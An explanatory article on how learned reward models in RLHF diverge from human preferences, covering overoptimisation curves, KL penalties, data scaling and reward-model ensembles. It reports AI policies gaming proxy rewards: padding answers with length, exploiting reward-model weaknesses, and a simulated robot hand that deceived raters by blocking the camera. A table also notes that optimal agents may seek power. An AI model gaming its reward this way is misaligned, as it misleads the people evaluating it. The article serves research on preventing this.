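# Keeping learned rewards close to human preferences in RLHF: model design, feedback collection and evaluation

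## How a learned reward comes apart from what people want

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers fit a second model to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, most people can tell which of two summaries is better, even if they could not write a good summary or define one. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces RLHF's popularity to work in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still treats it as a central way of fitting language models to human preferences.

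The reward model is the weak point because its scores only estimate what people want, based on a limited number of human judgements. Training the language model hard to maximise these scores favours answers whose scores are too high. Developers have tried to narrow the gap between the scores and people's preferences by building better reward models, collecting better feedback and evaluating the language model repeatedly during training. Which of these helps depends on what causes the gap.

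### Comparisons, reward model, policy

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-documented early case, an OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. First, raters, the people who judge answers to produce training data, saw a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The summaries came from the current model, its starting version and the people who had written the posts. The published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons.

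The next step turned the comparisons into a reward model, which gives any answer a single number. Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already summarise, added a layer that outputs one number, and trained it to predict the raters' choices. No rater ever supplied a score. To get from scores to choices, the standard method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

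P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training lowers a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picked A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater picked B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the update pushes A's score down and B's up.

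Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. The summarisation team set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

The last step trains the language model itself. Reinforcement learning calls it the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model and raises the probability of those that score well. The score is the proxy reward, because it stands in for the preference itself. Training on the proxy reward alone often ends in nonsensical text, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty. For prompts x and answers y, training maximises

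average of r(x, y) − β × KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy)

KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the trained policy has moved from where it started. It is the average, over answers the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. An answer that has become 20 times as likely contributes log 20, or about 3 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.3 points from that answer's reward. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

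Best-of-n is a simpler way to use a reward model and changes no weights. The developer draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 1.8 nats for 16 draws, about 6 for 1,000, and about 10 for 60,000.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, though. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in reward. They also found that the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the answers at a given distance, a result they thought might be sensitive to their training settings. In their experiments, the penalty therefore limited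 the damage from a bad reward without correcting it.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. As Liu and colleagues point out, DPO still assumes that each answer has one underlying score and that the Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices, so any flaws in those assumptions affect DPO too.

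### Three sources of misspecification

Reward misspecification is any mismatch between the reward that training maximises and what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy reward as misspecified when it ranks answers differently from the true objective. The mismatch can arise from too little data, a reward model of the wrong form, or labels that do not record what people want.

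Too little data produces estimation error. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the number of possible texts grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length, and a common vocabulary has 32,000 word-pieces. Raters can judge only a tiny fraction of these texts. Even if every label is right and the reward model fits all of them perfectly, many other reward functions fit them equally well, and almost all of those are wrong on other texts. Stiennon and colleagues saw this problem when they tested their reward models on deliberately bad summaries. Their model with 6.7 billion parameters scored a post's title above the same title written out twice in only 58.4% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. A model with 1.3 billion parameters did so in 84.6% of cases, so the larger model was not more reliable on this test. The remedies for estimation error are more comparisons,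 reward models that generalise better, ensembles of reward models whose members disagree where data are scarce, and new comparisons of the answers the policy has started to give.

Representation error would remain even with unlimited comparisons, because the reward model cannot express the true preference. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rater who values every type A answer at 1, and values type B answers at 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The rater picks A in 60% of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model given only the type will score A about 0.4 above B, even though the rater values B at 4 on average. More comparisons would only make the 0.4 estimate more precise, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how much better one is. A single score also averages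 over raters who want different things, and Chaudhari and colleagues observe that the result can be inconsistent with every individual's preferences. The remedy is a different reward model, such as one that outputs several scores or a distribution, or one that writes out a judgement before scoring.

The remaining source is label error, where the recorded choice differs from what the rater wants, or would want after looking carefully. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand, trained on human judgements of flat images, that learned to place itself between the camera and the object. The raters mistook this for progress towards grasping the object.

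Some labels may not record a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two feedback datasets for raters who had judged the same or nearly the same material more than once. One rater gave an identical exchange, a greeting and a stock reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the dataset on harmful requests, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This tendency toward lower scores matters because collecting more labels would not average it out, as it would purely random errors.

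This evidence is limited because the raters gave scores on a scale rather than pairwise choices, and consistent raters are not necessarily right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model. They also acknowledge that a Bradley–Terry model with a reliability parameter for each rater could account for some of the inconsistency. But they argue that this parameter cannot distinguish a rater who has no view from one whose view shifts with the wording, and that the two need different treatment.

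Label errors are hard to find once the data has been collected. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, sometimes with an unreliable rater identifier, and almost never anything about the rater's condition at the time. Remedies should therefore be applied during collection, through the choice of raters, their instructions, and help with answers they cannot easily check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking and expert labels where raters prefer fluent but wrong answers, specific guidelines where helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, and calibration tasks with periodic audits where raters' standards drift.

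The sources of mismatch between a learned reward and what people want overlap in practice. A reward model may give long answers higher scores because raters preferred them, because training exaggerated a pattern that held only in the training data, or both.

Small errors in the learned reward matter, whatever their source, because training magnifies them. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the learned reward and β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the reward model overrates an answer by half a point and β is 0.1, the error alone multiplies that answer's odds relative to a correctly scored answer by e^5, or about 148. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part and shows that both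 parts enter this multiplier. Its appendix constructs a case with two answers in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward had looked predictive in training.

### Measuring the divergence

Proxy divergence is the gap between the proxy reward and the true preference on the answers that the policy produces. The easiest statistic to compute is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. It does not measure proxy divergence directly, because the held-out answers usually resemble the training answers. In the summarisation project, the larger reward model matched the raters' choice in 69.7% of comparisons between summaries from the starting policy, but in only 62.3% of comparisons between summaries from a policy trained with human feedback. The drop is probably due in part to harder comparisons,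 since agreement among raters also fell, from about 71% to about 60%.

The most direct way to measure the gap between a learned reward and human preferences is to collect new human judgements. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, then had raters compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training the raters' judgements diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became negatively correlated with them. New judgements are expensive, and Casper and colleagues point out that training and evaluation both rely on human approval, so their failures will tend to be correlated. If raters could not spot a false claim during training, similar raters working under similar conditions will miss it during evaluation too.

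To avoid the expense of human raters, Gao and colleagues used a reward model in their place. They used this gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. This let them optimise a policy against a proxy and measure the gold reward at every stage. Much of the research on overoptimisation, the stage of training at which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls, uses this design.

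In a gold-reward experiment, the gold model's scores define what the simulated people want, so the labels are correct by definition and the experiment cannot test any remedy for label error. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. The design also makes the gold model's preferences easier for the proxy models to represent, because both share an architecture and give one score per answer. This rules out preferences that a single score could not express. A remedy that closed the whole gap between proxy and gold rewards in such an experiment would have dealt mainly with estimation error, and its value with mistaken, misled or divided raters would still be unknown.

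Some tasks have answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass unit tests. Developers can compare the proxy reward with correctness there, and this is the only one of these measurements that can expose label error without asking anyone for a judgment. Wang and colleagues point out, however, that a checker of final answers gives full marks to a lucky guess or to invented reasoning that reaches the right answer. Such a checker also can't measure tone, tact or whether a summary covers what matters.

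### Tractable and fundamental problems, as seen in 2023

Casper and colleagues sorted 23 problems with RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which could be overcome only by a method that is no longer RLHF.

| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative raters; raters with harmful biases; deliberate poisoning of data; careless mistakes; raters who see only part of the situation; biased choice of examples | Raters cannot judge hard tasks well; raters can be misled; quality costs money; richer feedback takes more effort |
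| Reward model | Evaluation is difficult and expensive | One person's values do not fit a reward function; one function cannot represent a diverse society; the model generalises wrongly even from correct labels; optimising an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking |
| Policy | Training is unstable; policies remain open to attack; the starting model brings its own biases; answers lose variety | Good behaviour in training may not carry over to deployment; optimal agents tend to seek power |
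| Reward model and policy together | Each shifts the data that the other depends on; fresh labels can come too early or too late | None |

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. By "fundamental" they mean that RLHF cannot remove a problem completely, though remedies could still shrink it a good deal. For example, they count wrong generalisation from correct labels as fundamental because no finite sample covers every possible answer, but they also say that better sampling can and should reduce it. They call the problem of a diverse society a limit of AI alignment in general more than of RLHF. They class six of the ten problems with human feedback as tractable, but only one of the five with the reward model. These counts are only a rough guide, because the classification is a judgement from 2023 with a sentence or two of argument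 per problem and no estimate of how much each one contributes to the gap between the learned reward and what people want.

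## Larger reward models and more comparisons

The simplest ways to reduce estimation error are to use a larger reward model and to train it on more comparisons. Gao and colleagues built their gold-reward experiment to measure how much each one helps.

### The overoptimisation curve

All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and was already trained to imitate human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. Gao and colleagues first trained every proxy reward model on the same 90,000 comparisons and varied only the model's size. Then they fixed the size and varied the number of comparisons. They optimised the policy against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO, and shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

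One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among the answers. Of 10 draws, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold reward was 0.48. Of 100 draws, it scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold reward was −0.34. Of 30,000 draws, it picked a definition of a pothole, which had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model had scored a wrong answer above the right one, but this design cannot count that as an error.

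Single prompts are this erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues expressed it in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how much gold reward the policy gains per unit of distance d early on, and β describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces that gain. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, gold reward is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and returns to zero at d = 5, where the answers are no better than the starting policy's. The peak corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. Returning to zero would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws, so in practice best-of-n rarely loses all of its gain. Halving β to 0.1 would double the peak reward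 and move the peak to d = 5.

The reinforcement learning curve bends more gently because log d grows more slowly than d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4. The two β values are not comparable because they multiply different quantities. The formula is inaccurate very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope.

Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it predicted the gold reward well when they tested it on 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which is the only one of the two rewards that a developer can observe during real training. A developer cannot tell from a rising proxy reward where true preference peaks.

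### What size and data change

Larger reward models had better curves. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted reward models of every size, and β fell as model size increased.

Gao and colleagues explain the coefficients through two ways in which a proxy can fail. One is plain noise. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent, normally distributed error, then selecting for high proxy reward partly selects for lucky errors. Each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, a share of a point of gold reward equal to

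variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of error)

If the error has a third of the gold reward's variance, the share is 0.75. This kind of noise slows the rise in gold reward but never reverses it, so it cannot explain why the curve later falls. Gao and colleagues explain the fall by answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They attribute β mostly to this failure, which would mean that larger reward models help mainly by scoring unfamiliar answers more accurately.

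More comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients followed no clean formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the average held-out loss only to 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave 0.684 and did not change the gold reward, whereas training once on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a substantially higher gold reward.

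Above the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster with more data. They did not reach the threshold with much less data than small ones, although Gao and colleagues note that other internal OpenAI results contradicted this. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to best-of-n optimization, regardless of model size and amount of training data.

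Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimise more, though they tried only two policy sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better answers, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same.

### What a KL penalty can do

Reward models of any size have some error, and the usual safeguard is a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without raising the gold reward. Because this widened the gap between the two, they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

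*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a reason to expect little more from the penalty. The penalty narrows the set of policies, but training still maximises a misspecified reward over that set. Distance from the starting policy is also only a rough guide to where the reward model is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests a method that keeps the policy to answers resembling the reward model's training data. The method avoided overoptimisation at KL divergences where ordinary penalties had failed. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), weakening the penalty during training worked notably better than keeping it fixed. Periodically resetting the reference policy, from which the penalty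 measures distance, worked better still.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when a KL penalty is enough in theory. It treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If the error is independent of the true reward and both are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution, then loosening the penalty can raise true reward without limit. This guarantee fails if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common. Suppose that, with probability c/t, the policy gives an answer that the reward model overrates by t points. This adds c to the average proxy reward however large t is, while the KL divergence from the starting policy shrinks towards zero as t grows. The policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying almost identical to its starting version and giving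 no better answers.

Real reward models do not seem to be this bad. Kwa and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reward model score 16,000 texts from a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats. But errors in real reward models are probably not independent of the true reward, so the theory's reassuring result does not strictly apply either. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

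### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

If a penalty or limit on KL divergence mainly determines where optimization stops, a developer needs to know the right stopping point for a given amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that, with M comparisons and a KL limit of K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

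They prove this in a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible answers, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer suitable with probability p. The starting policy picks a suitable answer without knowing anything about the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use the comparisons, and its gain over μ obeys

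gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K comes from a standard inequality that limits how much an average can change when a distribution moves by K nats. With normally distributed rewards, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal and sum to σ√(2K).

The part with M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of these suit a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about the other answers, so their expected reward is still μ. Even with the exact reward of every compared answer, a policy could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws. The best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. Setting N to 1 + 2pM completes the bound, where the extra 1 allows for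 falling back on an average answer.

This argument holds however the policy uses the comparisons, so under these assumptions no reward model, however large, can beat the bound. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to it. They take about √(2M) answers, compare every pair, and let the policy choose the highest-ranked answer from a random subset whose size depends on K. For large M and K, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound. The same growth rate holds when the labels are noisy choices from a Bradley–Terry model.

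The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. A 500-fold increase in data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(log M) by 40%, from about 2.53 to 3.55. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add only about three quarters as much as the first. The amount of optimisation the data can support also grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log(pM), so 500 times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 6 nats.

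The weakest assumption is that the answers' rewards are independent. This leaves out what makes reward models useful, which is that a comparison between two answers also gives information about similar answers. In the theory, comparisons carry over between prompts only through p, the share of answers that suit any one prompt, because different prompts have more answers in common when p is larger. Overoptimisation also can't occur in the theory, because the proxy in its proof equals the average gold reward given the comparisons. Maximising this proxy harder can never lower the expected gold reward, and the gain levels off. The fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured comes from reward models that are less well calibrated than this proxy.

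Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 user prompts, paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. They repeated the analysis with a method that reweights the same answers to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In some runs they also added noise that flipped about a third of the labels.

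For each setting, they fitted a + b√(log M) to the peak gold rewards of ten proxies. The fits explained 95% to 99% of the variation. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. In the basic setting, with the smallest proxy and best-of-n, these alternatives explained 57% and 80% of the variation, respectively.

Plain log M comes much closer to matching the fit of √(log M). In that same basic setting, it explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% for √(log M), and a statistical test found no significant difference between them. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, log M fitted very slightly better. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies under both optimisation methods. The test found no significant difference for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels and reweighting. The choice between the two would matter for very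 large datasets, because under plain log M a second 500-fold increase would add as much as the first. The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, so the value of more comparisons cannot be separated from the value of more varied ones.

Aouad and colleagues found evidence that adding comparisons labelled by another model brings strongly diminishing returns, though the exact curve remains uncertain. They leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

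### When more comparisons do not help

Anthropic fitted an earlier formula to real human comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the ranking accuracy of a reward model with P parameters and D comparisons on helpfulness is roughly

0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

By this formula, a tenfold increase in comparisons improves accuracy about twice as much as a tenfold increase in parameters. The formula did not hold for the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues, where the behaviour of reward models changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

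Much larger datasets show that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the question. On questions with checkable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving, while the smallest did not improve on any test. On subjective preferences, more data did not help at any model size. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that forum voters' tastes conflict with those of the raters behind the tests, for example over answer length. If so, training on more votes would fit the models more precisely to the voters' preferences, which are the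 wrong ones for these tests.

Label errors can cancel the benefit of scale. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on public comparisons. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs left the reward model no better than the initial one. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 carefully selected pairs had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a smaller test, filtering the data with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by human annotators raised it by 2.3. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues could have seen this effect, because even their noisy labels came from the preference they wanted the proxy to learn.

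### Reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters

Across developers, too, a larger reward model is not always harder to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good answer and an answer written to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. On most types of attack, a 20-billion-parameter model did worse than 3- and 8-billion-parameter models from another developer. These models differ in both training data and size, so the comparison shows only that a large reward model can still be easy to exploit.

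A cleaner comparison comes from Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on a family of reasoning models from the chip maker NVIDIA. They trained four reward models of different sizes from the same model family, Qwen2.5, on a mixture of about 82,000 comparisons. On RewardBench, a standard test of ranking accuracy, the score rose with every increase in size:

| Parameters in the reward model | RewardBench, overall (%) | RewardBench, difficult chat (%) |
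| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 92.0 | 85.1 |
| 14 billion | 93.2 | 87.7 |
| 32 billion | 93.6 | 89.0 |
| 72 billion | 95.2 | 89.7 |

They also tried starting from the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model, which had already been trained on 15 million forum comparisons. It did better than the ordinary model of the same size early in training but finished slightly behind it, at 94.1% overall.

The differences mattered more once the reward models were used for training. Wang, Lee and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with the same procedure. They tested the resulting policies on ArenaHard, where a language model judges answers to 500 difficult user prompts, and reported scores with and without a statistical correction for length and formatting. The policy trained with the largest reward model had the best corrected score. With the smallest, the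 corrected score was well below the uncorrected one, because the policy had raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. The policy trained with that model also scored about 3% higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while programming results differed by less than 1%.

Reward models only three points apart on RewardBench therefore differed greatly in how easily the policy could exploit them. This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that larger reward models mainly reduce β. The evidence is less direct, however, because the gap was measured by another language model's verdicts rather than by a gold reward or new human judgements.

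The smaller reward model also needed more measures to keep training stable. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model and a small KL penalty, the policy was best at 350 steps and then began to collapse. Averaging the training signal over whole answers and limiting extreme rewards moved the best point to 950 steps. The uncorrected ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8, but the corrected score rose only from 43.1 to 45.8, and it had been 46.6 before the limit on extreme rewards was added. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different policy, the corrected score was 89.4 without the KL penalty and the other two measures, and 89.1 with all three. Wang, Lee and colleagues use the KL penalty only when training is unstable. They never varied it alone, so these runs do not show how much it contributed to stability.

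Training against even the largest reward model made NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model worse at following explicit instructions. The model gained 20 points on ArenaHard but lost nearly 21 on IFEval, a test in which a program checks whether answers obey instructions such as word limits. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward model, which favoured qualities that people generally like even where these conflicted with the exact instruction. They recovered the loss with a further round of training that used the program's checks as the reward.

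## Ensembles of reward models

A larger reward model must be built on a larger pretrained language model, and pretraining takes a lot of compute. Fine-tuning several copies of an existing model takes much less, and a developer can combine the copies' scores into one reward. Such an ensemble is harder to exploit than a single reward model if its members make different mistakes. Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to give similar scores to answers that resemble the training data. The comparisons don't determine the scores of unfamiliar answers, so those scores can depend on accidents of training, such as the order of the examples. If one member overrates an answer by accident, the others will probably give it ordinary scores, and the policy will gain little reward by producing it.

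### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores that J reward models give an answer:

mean: the average of the J scores

worst case: the lowest of the J scores

penalised mean: the average − λ × the variance of the J scores

The coefficient λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. Suppose five reward models all give answer A a score of 2, while four of them give answer B a 1 and the fifth gives it a 7. The mean is 2 for A and 2.2 for B, so a single faulty score makes B win. The worst-case rule gives A a 2 and B a 1, so A wins. The variance of B's scores is 5.76, so with λ = 0.5 its penalised mean is 2.2 − 2.88 = −0.68. A's scores have no variance, so its penalised mean stays at 2 and it wins again.

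That −0.68 is lower than any of the five scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain why by deriving all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who shifts weight towards the most pessimistic members and pays β for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The reward that results is

−β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

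A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the worst case. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. For answer B, the exact formula with β = 1 gives 1.22. The penalised mean gives B a much lower score because it matches the exact formula only when scores are normally distributed, and B has four scores that agree and one that is far too high.

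Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalised mean for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate anything beyond the mean and variance. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% of the true value. The penalty also helps only to the extent that the members' disagreement correlates with their error.

### Gains against a gold reward

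Coste and colleagues used open models to repeat the gold-reward experiment of Gao and colleagues. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five members, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on identical data. The members differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

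With reward models of 44 million parameters and best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, all three ensemble rules achieved a higher final gold reward than the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still overoptimised, while the other two rules did not. The improvement on a typical prompt was smaller than these percentages suggest. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice above a single reward model's choice on only about 58% of prompts, whichever rule the ensemble used. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the figure was 72% for the mean and 74% for the penalised mean.

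The choice of rule mattered more when Coste and colleagues trained the policy with PPO. With noisy labels and the smallest reward models, of 7 million parameters, the policy trained on the mean beat those trained on a single reward model 51% of the time. Policies trained on the worst case and the penalised mean did so 58% and 59% of the time. With 44 million parameters, these two rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty weighted at 0.01, which caused no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced gold reward.

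The members' disagreement during training helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only about 20% when it maximised the penalised mean. Maximising the mean led the policy towards answers that some members overrated.

A developer could not have used held-out loss to pick the best of the five members in advance. The losses were nearly the same, and the small differences did not predict which members the policy would exploit. The policy did not overoptimise against the member with the highest loss, but it did against some with lower losses. This counts against the weak evidence from Gao and colleagues that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust.

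Randomly flipped labels cannot give five reward models the same wrong preference, so these gains apply only to estimation error and random label noise. Coste and colleagues also leave open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep collecting new comparisons during training.

### Mistakes that all members share

Ensembles did less well on real human comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The models at each size differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per size and task. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

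Eisenstein and colleagues also had to align the members' scores. Each reward model can have a different zero point for each prompt, and the lowest of five scores is not meaningful when the zero points differ. They added a small term to the training loss that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

The 25 reward models of a given size were similarly accurate on held-out data. On Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% ranking accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 64 summaries, they agreed only 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% if they did not.

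Reward models of 3 billion parameters chose the answers, and a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons scored them. The table gives the share of prompts on which the larger model scored the chosen answer above the starting policy's answer.

| Reward used for choosing | Summaries, best of 64 (%) | Helpfulness, best of 32 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reward model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
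| Five with shared pretraining, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Five with separate pretraining, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Five with separate pretraining, worst case | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Separate pretraining helped, and averaging the models' rewards worked better than taking the lowest. But the main attraction of ensembles is that they need little extra compute, and pretraining five models from scratch gives that up. Five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters reached 85.0% on summaries and 79.2% on helpfulness, about the same as one model of 3 billion. A developer with enough compute for separate pretraining could get much of the same benefit from a larger reward model.

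Ensembles made a bigger difference in reinforcement learning with small reward models. On the helpfulness task, with reward models of 220 million parameters, Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025. The judge's average reward fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with one reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean of five that shared pretraining, and only from 1.75 to 1.22 with the mean of five pretrained separately.

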